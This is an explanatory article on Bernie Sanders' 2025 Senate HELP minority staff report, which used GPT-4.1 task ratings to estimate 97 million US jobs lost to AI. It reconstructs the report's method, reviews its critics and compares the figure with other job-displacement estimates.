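# Bernie Sanders' 2025 report on AI job losses: its method, its critics and its defence

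## What did the report claim, and how did it reach 97 million jobs?

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, released on 6 October 2025, is a report on how artificial intelligence (AI) and automation could affect employment in the United States. The minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee wrote it at the direction of Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who leads the committee's minority side as ranking member. Its best-known finding is that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years.

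Sanders had asked the staff to examine how "artificial labor", their term for AI and automation used in place of workers, could affect people's livelihoods. They read investor transcripts and corporate filings, compared companies' layoffs with their profits and executive pay, and asked a language model a question about the whole economy. On this basis they argued for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a robot tax on large corporations, worker-elected board members and a doubling of union membership, among other measures.

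The staff estimated that 97 million jobs would be displaced, meaning that workers would lose their present jobs because a technology does the work. *Occupations with the most job growth*, a table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts total US employment in 2023 at 167.8 million, so the estimate is about 58% of all jobs that year. The staff did not subtract new jobs, so the figure is not net job loss, which is jobs eliminated minus jobs created over the same period. The Bureau's table does give a net figure, and projects that total employment will grow by 6.7 million between 2023 and 2033. Both numbers could be right only if more than 100 million new jobs were also created.

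The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, gave the figure as "up to 97 million jobs", which sounds like the top of a range, although the staff did not calculate one. On the day of release, Axios, in *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*, called the work a "ChatGPT-based analysis". This is a fair description because the entire 97 million figure is based on one model's ratings of job tasks.

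### From task ratings to lost jobs

The HELP minority staff started with the list of 867 occupations in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. Of these occupations, 774 had detailed tasks, 15,638 in all, or about 20 per occupation. The staff say in a footnote that they excluded some military and creative jobs, but they don't name them. O*NET divides an occupation's tasks into core tasks, which are central to it, and supplemental tasks, which are less important or less common. In O*NET's *Home Health Aides* entry, for instance, bathing patients is a core task and changing dressings is a supplemental one. Of the 15,638 tasks, 11,905 were core and 3,733 were supplemental.

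They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, put each task into one of four classes according to what AI technology could do within ten years:

- the task could not be automated;
- it could be automated with a human in the loop, that is, with a person still taking part;
- it could be partially automated;
- it could be fully automated.

The staff counted automated machines as "AI technology", along with language models and other software, so GPT-4.1's forecast had to cover robotics too.

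Next the staff averaged the ratings within each occupation, counting core tasks double. If each class has a numerical value, the result, which they call an automation score, is

automation score = (2 × sum of core-task values + sum of supplemental-task values) ÷ (2 × number of core tasks + number of supplemental tasks).

The staff converted the score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied that percentage by the occupation's 2023 employment, and added up the results. They published the twenty occupations with the largest losses. Six of them appear below with Bureau of Labor Statistics employment figures.

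| Occupation | Employment, 2023 | Jobs replaced in ten years | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 3,734,100 | 3,310,372 | 89% |
| Laborers and freight, stock, and material movers, hand | 3,004,800 | 2,441,400 | 81% |
| Registered nurses | 3,300,100 | 1,309,563 | 40% |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 2,211,300 | 1,031,940 | 47% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,562,000 | 992,214 | 64% |
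| Software developers | 1,692,100 | 920,265 | 54% |

The seven-digit precision comes from the employment data and the multiplication, and doesn't show how accurate the forecast is. The staff wrote that no one knows exactly what will happen.

### The missing steps

The twenty published rows add up to 32.3 million jobs, a third of the total. The other roughly 65 million come from more than 750 occupations whose results the staff did not publish.

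The staff did not publish the prompt either, so readers can't see how it described the four classes or whether it included examples. They reported no repeat runs, although a language model can answer the same question differently between runs. That may not matter much, because random variation would largely cancel out in the sum of 15,638 ratings, but a consistent bias in one direction would not. The obvious way to detect such a bias is to have people rate a sample of the same tasks, and the staff reported no such check.

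The report also omits the number assigned to each class and the rule that turned an automation score into a share of workers displaced. The job-loss estimate depends heavily on both, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose, for illustration, that an occupation has 100,000 workers and ten tasks. Of its six core tasks, one could not be automated, two could be automated with a human in the loop, two could be partially automated and one could be fully automated. The other four tasks are supplemental, one in each class. Core tasks count double, so the total weight is 16. If the four classes are worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the core tasks contribute 2 × (0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1) = 6 and the supplemental tasks contribute 2, so the score is 8/16. If the share of workers displaced equals the score, 50,000 people lose their jobs.

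Someone else might count only full automation, reasoning that nobody is displaced if a person is still in the loop or a machine does only part of the task. The core tasks then contribute 2 and the supplemental tasks 1, giving a score of 3/16, or 18,750 jobs. The two versions use the same model ratings and differ only in their class values, yet the higher estimate is more than two and a half times the lower.

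Most of the staff's method can be worked out from the numbers they printed. Their figure for truck drivers, 1,031,940 jobs, is exactly 7/15 of the 2,211,300 drivers in the Bureau's table. The figure for home health aides is more informative because the task list is short enough to check. O*NET has 11 core and 4 supplemental tasks for them, excluding two recent additions with no importance rating yet, which makes 26 units of weight. If the class values are thirds, every possible score is a multiple of 1/78. The staff's figure of 1,574,601 jobs is, to the nearest whole number, 31/78 of the Bureau's employment figure of 3,961,900. Class values in halves or quarters cannot produce that number.

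Eleven of the staff's twenty rows have a matching employment figure in the Bureau's table, and all eleven fit the same pattern exactly. So the staff very probably used scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and treated the score as the share of workers displaced. There is no sign that they lowered that share to account for cost, regulation, or employers who could automate a task but choose not to. It is unclear from the figures which of the two middle classes was scored 1/3 and which 2/3.

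An occupation can therefore lose a large part of its workforce in the staff's table even if the model rated none of its tasks as fully automatable. The home health aides' score of 31/78 would result, for example, if twelve of the fifteen tasks were worth a third and the other three (two core, one supplemental) were worth two thirds. GPT-4.1 may have rated them differently, but the published figure of nearly 1.6 million lost jobs is compatible with those ratings, and only the task-level ratings would show what happened. In principle, any occupation could score up to two thirds without a single fully automatable task, and fourteen of the twenty scored in that range. Fast food workers' score of 89%, however, is possible only if fully automatable tasks carry at least 66% of the weight.

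### Home health and personal care aides

The same arithmetic shows an error in the staff's table. The table lists 1,574,601 jobs (40%) for home health aides and 973,098 jobs (25%) for personal care aides. Dividing jobs by percentages gives about 3.9 million workers in each occupation, or nearly 8 million altogether.

There were not that many aides. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a single figure for "home health and personal care aides", 3,961,900 in 2023. Its May 2023 employer survey, which leaves out the self-employed, also has one figure, 3,689,350, with a note that it covers both occupations. O*NET lists the two occupations separately. According to *Data sources for Home Health Aides*, a page on the O*NET-based careers site My Next Move, the Bureau's wage and state employment data for home health aides come from the combined category. Anyone matching O*NET's occupations to the Bureau's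 numbers by occupation code could easily assign the combined figure to each.

The staff evidently used the full combined workforce of 3,961,900 in both rows, so the calculation counts many of the same people twice among the displaced. O*NET's *Personal Care Aides* entry has 8 core and 3 supplemental tasks, which gives 19 units of weight, and 14/57 of 3,961,900 is 973,098, exactly the staff's number.

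This has little effect on the total. The correct loss would be 1,574,601 jobs if all these workers were home health aides and 973,098 if all were personal care aides. The true mix is somewhere in between, so the two rows together overstate the loss by 1.0 to 1.6 million jobs. Subtracting that leaves roughly 95.4 to 96 million, which is still "nearly 100 million". We can't tell from twenty rows whether other O*NET occupations share an employment figure in the same way.

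### The study behind the method

The staff wrote that they were building on previous research and cited one study, *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues. The 2023 paper set out to measure how much American work large language models could affect. The staff cite the version published in *Science* in 2024. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI. Like the paper, the staff's report uses a language model to assign O*NET tasks labels from a short list, and gives core tasks double weight.

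Raters judged whether access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half with no loss of quality. They could rate a task as unexposed, directly exposed, or exposed only with additional software. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that a technology could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone loses work. Prescribing medication, an example from the instructions to raters, counts as exposed because software could suggest diagnoses and draft the prescription. The doctor would still have a job, because a human has to make the final decision.

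Eloundou and colleagues estimated that around 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Those figures count a task that needs additional software as half exposed. If such tasks are not counted at all, the share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed is only 3%, based on the human ratings. If they are counted in full, and image tools and other complementary technology are included, the share rises to as much as 49%. The results therefore depend on the weight given to the middle category, just as the staff's depend on the weights given to their two middle classes, but unlike the staff, Eloundou and colleagues published the results under each weighting. The 46% of jobs that the HELP minority staff quote from the *Science* version is a broad measure, since it includes future developments.

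The earlier study used human raters as well as GPT-4. The researchers labelled many tasks themselves and brought in annotators with experience of reviewing OpenAI models' output. They gave GPT-4 similar instructions, adjusted to bring its ratings closer to the human ones. They treated the human ratings as their main results, but acknowledged that the annotators came from a narrow range of occupations and might misjudge unfamiliar jobs.

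On direct exposure alone, the human raters and GPT-4 gave the same answer 81% of the time. Both considered most tasks unexposed, which made frequent agreement likely, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. On the measure that counts software-dependent tasks as half exposed, they agreed 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.59. Their ratings were much closer when averaged over whole occupations, but on the broadest measure GPT-4 still rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, against 15 for the human raters.

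The wording of the prompt mattered too. When the researchers gave GPT-4 slightly different instructions, the average occupation's score fell from 0.33 to 0.26. The same percentage drop would cut the staff's total by about 20 million jobs. This is only a guide to scale, because the staff used a later model, GPT-4.1, and asked it a different question. It is still a reason to want to see the staff's prompt.

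The staff changed more than the method's wording. Eloundou and colleagues considered only language models and software, and told raters to assume no physical tools beyond ordinary laptop equipment and those a task already involved. Under those rules, manual work scored close to zero. Dishwashers and short-order cooks were among 34 occupations in which neither people nor GPT-4 found any exposed task, and better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. The staff also asked about machines, over ten years, and their table lists fast food workers, hand laborers and shelf stockers among the five largest losses. Those estimates rest on GPT-4.1's expectations about robotics, for which the cited study offers no support, although it is reasonable to include robots in a forecast of automation.

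The staff multiplied an exposure score by employment and called the product displaced workers. Eloundou and colleagues did not take this step. They described exposure as a proxy for economic impact that does not distinguish technology that helps workers from technology that replaces them, and they did not predict how fast the technology would be adopted.

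## Which criticisms of the method hold up?

The report drew criticism from the right within a day and from the left within weeks. Free-market writers accused the staff of exaggerating job losses to justify taxes and regulation. Several critics on the left liked the 32-hour week and other proposals, but thought Sanders had uncritically accepted the technology industry's sales talk. Both sides shared some objections to the method.

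### Is a chatbot's answer evidence?

Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, asked in *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* what ChatGPT could possibly know about the number of jobs it would kill. Mark Sullivan, a senior writer at Fast Company, backed Sanders's warning about disruption, but in Fast Company Middle East's *Sanders* he doubted that ChatGPT has a reliable view of AI's effects on work today, let alone in ten years. Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, went furthest in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, a 2026 post on the Law and Political Economy Project's blog. He wrote that nobody should use language models to make public policy, because they produce plausible text whether or not it is true.

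Atkinson's employer, ITIF, takes money from the industry. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Anthropic and Nvidia among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. It also lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Walmart, four of the seven companies in the staff's table of layoffs and executive pay. This funding is relevant, but it isn't evidence that his criticisms are right or wrong.

The staff asked ChatGPT to label each of 15,638 tasks, then calculated the 97 million figure themselves. The objection would be decisive if they had asked ChatGPT how many jobs AI will destroy and printed the answer. But researchers can check task labels against human ones, whether or not the model understands anything. Scherer's ban would rule out even a model whose labels matched those of experts.

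These labels were also forecasts. Unlike software's ability to draft a decent letter today, a machine's ability to stock shelves in 2035 can't be tested yet. Comparing the labels with human ratings would only show whether GPT-4.1's forecasts match the raters' expectations. Atkinson and Sullivan are therefore right that the staff gave readers no reason to trust the model's forecasts, although the same criticism would apply to a panel of economists who gave no reasons for their ratings.

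The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's wording encouraged readers to think that the job numbers came straight from ChatGPT. The staff wrote that they "asked ChatGPT about job displacement" and headed their table "ChatGPT's prediction". Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, discussed the report in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *You Talked to Workers for This Labor Research... Right?* (2025), an episode of the podcast she hosts with Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Bender at first suspected that the numbers had come straight from the chatbot, but changed her mind after checking some percentages and reading the method on page 12.

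Atkinson seems to have misread that page. He wrote that the staff relied on an O*NET ranking of task complexity and assumed that AI would automate the simpler tasks. They used no such ranking. O*NET divides tasks into core and supplemental by importance, and GPT-4.1 made the judgments about automation. Atkinson used the supposed ranking to equate the report with an older forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, then counted that forecast's errors against Sanders.

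Decca Muldowney (2025) made a different mistake in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, published in the podcast's newsletter. She said the staff used ChatGPT "instead of using any real data", but the task lists and employment counts are real government data. Bender was closer to the truth on the podcast, where she applied the phrase "fake data" only to the task ratings. "Fake" is harsh, since the staff openly attributed the ratings to a model, but the ratings don't record any observed case of automation.

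### From tasks to workers

In *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, James Pethokoukis (2025), a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, objected that automating a task is different from eliminating a job. As he read the report, the staff assumed that if AI could do 60 to 70% of a job's tasks, 60 to 70% of the workers would lose their jobs. He admitted that he might have misread the method because the explanation was fuzzy. He also put the report to ChatGPT, partly for the irony, and said its assessment of the method was harsh, but that assessment is no better as evidence than the staff's ratings.

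The published job numbers show that his reading was very nearly right. It needs one correction, which strengthens his objection. Partly automatable tasks also add to the score, so a score of 60% doesn't necessarily mean that AI could do 60% of the tasks.

Bender and Hanna worked out the same step on air. Hanna had the logic right but guessed at the numbers, using 66% of 5 million fast food workers when the staff's figures were 89% of 3.7 million. Bender replied that work doesn't shrink like that when someone has to be present and responsible but is needed only from time to time.

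Her reply shows where the staff's rule could work and where it fails. Suppose 100 agents answer interchangeable phone calls and software takes over 60% of them. If people don't call more often and the remaining calls take no longer, 40 agents are enough. But if software takes over 60% of the work of a small hotel's only night receptionist, the hotel still needs someone at the desk all night. The staff's table has home health aides and nurses losing 40% of their jobs, but much of their work looks more like the receptionist's than the call agents'.

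Sullivan argued that a task taking up 10% of a worker's time might resist automation and save the job. That depends on whether the employer can give the remaining work to someone else. If ten clerks in one office each keep a tenth of their duties, the employer could give all of it to one clerk and dismiss nine, much as the staff's rule predicts, but this probably wouldn't be possible if the ten worked in different shops. Sullivan's example also relies on how long tasks take, which the staff never measured. Their weights count each core task of a home health aide as about 8% of the job, whether it takes five minutes a day or three hours.

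### Costs and new jobs

Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at AEI, objected in *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality* (2025) that the model barely accounts for the costs and benefits firms weigh before adopting a technology, or for how they would reassign tasks. He noted that a small change in method had once lowered estimates of job loss from 47% to 9%.

Rinehart's objection holds up, even though the staff did state an assumption about adoption. They called their result one possible future, in which "corporations decide to aggressively push forward with artificial labor". This covers employers' willingness to automate but leaves out price. Even an aggressive employer won't buy a kitchen robot that costs more than the cooks it replaces, and the largest loss in the staff's table is among fast food workers, whose low wages make the robot harder to justify.

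Atkinson's best-known criticism is that the staff committed the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so every automated job is lost permanently. He argues that when automation cuts costs, people receive the savings as lower prices, higher wages or higher profits, and that spending this money on other things creates jobs, mostly in existing occupations such as personal training.

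Counting displaced workers does not involve this fallacy, because the count implies nothing about whether they find other work. Readers do make the mistake if they take the 97 million as a permanent fall in employment, and the report's title encourages that reading by saying that AI could "destroy" nearly 100 million jobs.

Paul Steidler, in *Senator Sanders’ Doom Campaign on AI and Jobs*, written for the Lexington Institute, another think tank, wrongly said that the report does not address the new industries and roles that AI might generate. The staff addressed them in one paragraph, writing that artificial labor could also take jobs that would otherwise have been created, so telling a factory worker to learn to code is useless if AI does the coding. This is a sound answer in principle, because Atkinson's mechanism depends on the new spending going to work that people do. If machines do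 that work too, the spending creates few jobs.

But the staff's own scores don't go that far. In their table, 46% of software developers and 75% of personal care aides remain in work, so extra demand for software or care would still employ people. If machines take over a share *s* of the work in an occupation and employment falls in proportion, employment recovers when output reaches 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its old level. Personal care would have to grow by a third, and fast food to about nine times its present size.

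If 97 million of the economy's 167.8 million jobs went, output would have to reach about 2.4 times its old level to replace them. Over ten years that means growth of 9% a year, compared with 2.2% in 2025, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly. Less growth would be enough if spending shifted towards work that machines do badly, which is roughly what Atkinson expects. But if the staff were right about the scale of displacement, his mechanism would have to work very fast. He doesn't accept that scale, and the staff didn't estimate how many new jobs there would be. Their reply shows that a large net loss is possible, but not that it is likely.

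The staff also cited research finding that automation destroyed more jobs than it created between 1987 and 2016, reversing the earlier pattern. Atkinson countered that technology has not directly created more jobs than it eliminated in any decade since 1850, and that spending made up the difference. They therefore agree about the direct effect in recent decades but disagree about whether spending will continue to compensate for it. Specialists are divided too. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil sorts the most credible views into three groups: that AI will replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, that change will be gradual over several decades, and that AI will create more opportunities than it eliminates.

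### Does AI raise productivity at all?

Scherer rejected the forecast on grounds that Atkinson would not share, arguing that automation eliminates jobs by letting each worker produce more and that AI has brought no measurable gain in productivity. He cited a study in which AI tools made programmers 19% slower, although they thought the tools had made them faster by about the same amount.

The study came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, and used data from February to June 2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) described a follow-up study as unreliable because many developers now refused to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than a year earlier, but had only very weak evidence of how much. In a survey METR (2026) published that May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in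 speed and a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. These answers deserve caution because people in the earlier study had misjudged their own speed, but the 19% figure now gives Scherer little support.

National figures give him more support. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson put US productivity growth in 2025 at 2.7% and saw signs that AI was finally having an effect. The Economist's article in The Nightly called the evidence for large gains from AI thin, since output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that output per hour rose by roughly 2.5% over the year to early 2026. A stricter measure, which also accounts for capital and how hard firms are working their existing staff and equipment,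 rose by only 0.07%.

Productivity has risen, but economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. Even a clear answer for 2026 would be little evidence for or against a forecast that runs to 2035.

### Is 100 million a large number?

Rinehart also thought the figure lacked context. He wrote that between 4 and 6 million jobs are "lost" in a typical month, or 480 to 720 million separations in a decade. By his count, 100 million is at most about a fifth of the turnover that would happen anyway.

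This comparison doesn't work because separations include every departure from a job, even when the worker is replaced. If a waiter leaves a café and the owner hires another, that is one separation, but the café has as many jobs as before. Rinehart's totals imply that the average American job changes hands about three or four times in ten years. By his measure, abolishing all 170 million American jobs would come to only 24 to 35% of normal turnover. As Hanna said on the podcast, the staff's scenario is about permanent job losses, not churn. The people who held those jobs might still find other work.

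Other critics offered better comparisons. Atkinson, arguing about a different forecast, cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure that around 6% of US workers lose their jobs each year through downsizing or closures. That is about 10 million people a year, or 100 million in a decade, so the staff's estimate would roughly double the normal rate if all the losses were additional. Pethokoukis wrote that the economy eliminates nearly 2 million jobs every month but typically creates more than it eliminates. His figure implies nearly 240 million jobs eliminated in a decade, and the staff's estimate would add about 40% to that. By either comparison, the staff's estimate describes a severe shock, but one less unusual for the American labour market than it sounds.

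### Workers and executives

Sophie Song, a research associate at DAIR and the podcast's guest, objected that the staff asked ChatGPT about truck drivers when they could have asked the drivers themselves, who have a large and powerful union. The staff mention no interviews in their account of their work, which is an odd omission in a report that supports giving workers a say over technology.

Interviews with workers would have improved some parts of the estimate more than others. Drivers and nurses know which tasks take up their day and which ones a colleague could absorb, and the estimate lacks this information when it converts tasks into numbers of workers. But they have no special knowledge of robotics in 2035. They may not even know how AI has affected their jobs so far, as the researcher behind a worker survey published by Fortune (2026) in August acknowledged. That survey also excluded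 unemployed people.

Hanna was angry mainly about the people the staff did quote. They cited Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, Elon Musk and the consultancy McKinsey, and she called such sources "certified enemies of the working class". A milder version of her complaint is that people who sell AI gain when others believe it can replace workers. Sullivan, by contrast, called the executives' predictions "(arguably) more reliable" than ChatGPT's. Such predictions can change quickly. According to Fathom's *Old Playbooks, New Disruption*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2026 that the entry-level job losses he had braced for had not happened, and that he no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse".

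The staff used none of these quotations in the calculation, so the objection weakens the supporting case but doesn't affect the 97 million figure. The objection is also weaker when applied to companies' statements about their own plans. JPMorgan Chase, which presumably knows its own staffing plans, told investors that it expected the headcount of its operations team to fall by about 10% over five years. The staff handled one such statement carelessly. Their executive summary quotes Amazon's expectation that AI will shrink its corporate workforce, but omits its remarks that it will need more people in other types of jobs and that the net result is hard to know. Those remarks appear only in the fuller quotation eleven pages later.

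Song and Scherer both suspected that companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs they wanted anyway. The staff's table cannot show whether they are right, because it only lists layoffs alongside statements about technology. Walmart's 70,000 job cuts, for example, cover five years, starting before ChatGPT existed.

Two further criticisms concern inequality and don't affect the job estimate. Atkinson fairly faulted the staff for comparing total profits with average wages. But the figure he offered instead, a 649% rise in total wages, starts in 1982, while the staff's chart starts in 1973, and he doesn't say whether he adjusted it for inflation. Rinehart cited studies in which AI tools helped the weakest performers most. Bender answered that these studies measure differences in output, while Sanders was writing about income.

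### How the press carried the figure

Few of these doubts reached the first news reports. Axios, which had the story first, left ChatGPT out of its headline but mentioned it in the third paragraph. It quoted no outside economist, and for the "other side" it gave the Republican case against regulating AI. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* credited a "Senate report", although the document came from one committee's minority staff. It first mentioned ChatGPT in the fourth paragraph. In Fortune, Preston Fore (2025) mentioned ChatGPT only near the end of *100 million jobs could be wiped out from the U.S. alone*, saying that it had helped compile the list of jobs most at risk.

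Some outlets misreported the study. The Daily Beast's *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could Eliminate More Than 100M Jobs* overstated the figure in its headline but gave "nearly 100 million" in its text. FOX 29's *Senate report warns AI could eliminate 100M American jobs in next decade* described the study as "partly informed" by ChatGPT and mistook the twenty occupations with the largest losses for all those studied. The left-wing site Wonkette noted the irony of consulting ChatGPT, then wrote of at least 30 million people "who will be out of a job", where the staff had written "could".

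No AI company appears to have responded publicly to the staff's method. The closest any trade group came to a reply was a summary of the report by the CHRO Association, which represents chief human resources officers. The association noted the staff's admission of "tremendous uncertainty" but did not assess the calculation.

Academic labour economists also seem to have ignored the report. IBTimes UK wrote that many economists considered such projections speculative, but it named only Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution. He said that replacement is not the same as immediate job loss, but he may not have been talking about this report. Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student, described the ChatGPT method on the labour-law blog OnLabor but did not assess it. More than a year before the report appeared, the labour economist Harry Holzer (2024) wrote that AI might well replace particular tasks that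 don't make up most of what workers do. That is close to Pethokoukis's objection, but Holzer was writing about AI in general.

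## How does the figure compare with other studies and with what has happened since?

Published estimates of the share of jobs AI could affect range from about 5% to well over 60%, largely because researchers count different things. The staff claimed to estimate the share of workers who would lose their present jobs. Few other studies estimate that, and those that do give figures far below 58%.

### From 47% to 9%

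The most famous estimate before ChatGPT was Frey and Osborne's in *The Future of Employment* (2013), which put about 47% of US employment at risk of computerisation. Working with machine-learning researchers, they hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about, giving an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not. They trained a statistical model on these labels, using nine O*NET measures of abilities and conditions that machines cope with badly, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and the 47% is the share of employment in occupations with a probability above 70%. Frey and Osborne suggested a loose time frame of a decade or two, and they didn't forecast how many of these jobs would disappear.

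Atkinson, writing for ITIF, treats the figure as a failed prediction of job losses. By his numbers, employment of insurance underwriters, who tied with telemarketers and several other occupations for the highest probability (99%), rose by 16.4% between 2013 and the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, the safest occupation, fell by 8.9%. Two occupations out of 702 can't show that the whole ranking was wrong, and eight years is shorter than the decade or two Frey and Osborne suggested. But the example shows that employment can grow in an occupation with a very high score. This is a bigger problem for the staff than for Frey and Osborne, because the staff turned those scores directly into lost jobs.

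People in the same occupation also do different things. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used a survey in which workers in 21 countries described their own tasks. They applied the same 70% threshold to individual jobs instead of whole occupations and found that 9% of US jobs were at high risk. Bookkeeping clerks are an example of why this share was so much lower than Frey and Osborne's. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 98% probability of automation, but only about a quarter of the clerks in the survey did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Like Frey and Osborne, Sanders' staff used a single task list per occupation, and their table shows bookkeeping clerks losing 76% of their jobs.

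Rinehart attributed the fall from 47% to 9% to the accounting firm PwC, but the 9% estimate came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn. PwC's economists, Hawksworth and Berriman, estimated 38% for the United States, a figure that Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues include in a chart of earlier estimates in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). The mistake does little to weaken Rinehart's argument. PwC used the same survey as Arntz and colleagues but got a much higher result, which is another example of how much a change of method can affect the estimate.

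### Goldman Sachs and the 300 million jobs

The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff wrote that Goldman Sachs had predicted the worldwide loss of "300 million full-time jobs to automation". The article they cited, Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, says instead that AI "could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation". The staff quoted the end of the phrase but replaced "expose" with "loss". They also dropped "the equivalent of", although the bank's economists had reached the figure by adding up parts of many jobs. The same article cautions that not all of the automated work will lead to layoffs.

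Atkinson missed the error and argued that the "loss" of 300 million jobs was a small number. He also described Goldman's productivity forecast as a gain of 1.5% over ten years, but the economists meant almost 1.5 percentage points a year, or roughly 15% over the decade.

Hatzius and colleagues judged that generative AI could do 13 of O*NET's 39 types of work activity, up to a set level of difficulty. They assumed it could not automate jobs involving a lot of outdoor or physical work, and so estimated that a quarter of US work was exposed. After adjusting for the mix of industries in other countries, they arrived at 18% of work worldwide, which is their figure of 300 million jobs.

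They gave only an illustrative estimate of displacement. If AI replaces workers wherever it can do at least half of the job, and helps them where it can do 10 to 49%, it would replace 7% of US workers and help 63%.

For at least fifteen of the twenty occupations in the staff's table, the difference between 7% and the staff's 58% comes from GPT-4.1's ratings rather than from this rule for turning tasks into jobs. The rule eliminates every job in an occupation that scores above 50%, so it is harsher than the staff's rule for those occupations. All fifteen score that high, and eliminating them would remove about 37 million jobs, more than the 32.3 million that the staff calculated for the whole table. Even when Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would work with robots to automate physical tasks, they found only 35% of US work exposed.

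Goldman's economists have since estimated displacement from how many workers lost their jobs when earlier technologies raised productivity. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), published two months before the staff's report, estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7% of the US workforce, or 3 to 14% under other assumptions. In June 2026 Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, raised the estimate to about 9%, or 15 million workers over ten years. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* attributed the increase to a new method based on the flow of workers out of existing jobs. By October, Briggs was writing that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3%, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026).

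Briggs assumed throughout that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, so the increase from 6% to 9% doesn't reflect the improvement in AI over that year. Someone who expects a larger productivity gain should expect more displacement too. The staff's total is still about six and a half times Goldman's.

Briggs also expects the displaced workers to find other jobs. In Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*, a podcast transcript from June 2026, he said that the US economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, so creating jobs 5% faster would absorb everyone AI displaces. If AI displaced as many workers as the staff estimate, job creation would have to speed up by about a third.

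### Exposed jobs and profitable automation

In January 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, in which Cazzaniga and colleagues found that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide and about 60% in advanced economies. They then separated the jobs in which AI would probably help the worker from those it could take over, using factors such as how serious a mistake would be. Judges are highly exposed, for example, but few societies would let a machine rule on cases unsupervised. In advanced economies, 27% of jobs were exposed and likely to benefit from AI, while 33% were exposed and less likely to benefit. The 33% figure is closer to what the staff wanted to know, but it still measures risk and doesn't predict when workers would lose their jobs.

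Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, accounted for the cost of automation. The staff cite his historical research on automation, but not his forecast for AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he started from the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, which imply that about 20% of US tasks, weighted by pay, are exposed to AI. He multiplied this by 23%, the share of exposed tasks that an earlier study of computer vision had found would be worth automating within ten years, to get 4.6% of tasks. MIT Sloan reports that he expected AI to raise US GDP by only around 1% over the decade.

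Applying the same 23% to the staff's estimate would reduce it from 97 million to about 22 million, or 13% of jobs. This is a rough guide at best, because the percentage comes from one kind of software and AI costs change quickly. Acemoglu's starting estimate of exposure is also open to dispute, since Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected impact of generative AI on future productivity growth* puts exposure at 40% of labour income, almost twice his figure.

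Forecasts of net job loss are rarer, but Acemoglu gave one on the Goldman podcast in June 2026. He expected AI to reduce employment by "less than two to four percent" within five years, with larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing mainly in replacing workers. A breakthrough in combining AI with robots would change his view most, because physical tasks make up about half of the work in the US economy.

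| Source | Exposure, displacement or net loss | What the figure covers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Exposure | US workers in occupations very likely to be automatable | A decade or two | 47% |
| Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn | Exposure | US jobs very likely to be automatable, judged one by one | None fixed | 9% |
| Hatzius and colleagues | Exposure | Work worldwide | None fixed | 18%, equal to 300 million jobs |
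| Hatzius and colleagues | Displacement, as an illustration | US jobs | None fixed | 7% |
| IMF | Exposure | Jobs worldwide; in advanced economies | None fixed | 40%; 60% |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Exposure, profitable tasks only | US tasks | Ten years | 4.6% |
| Briggs, in Lichtenberg | Displacement | Workers | About ten years | Up to 9% |
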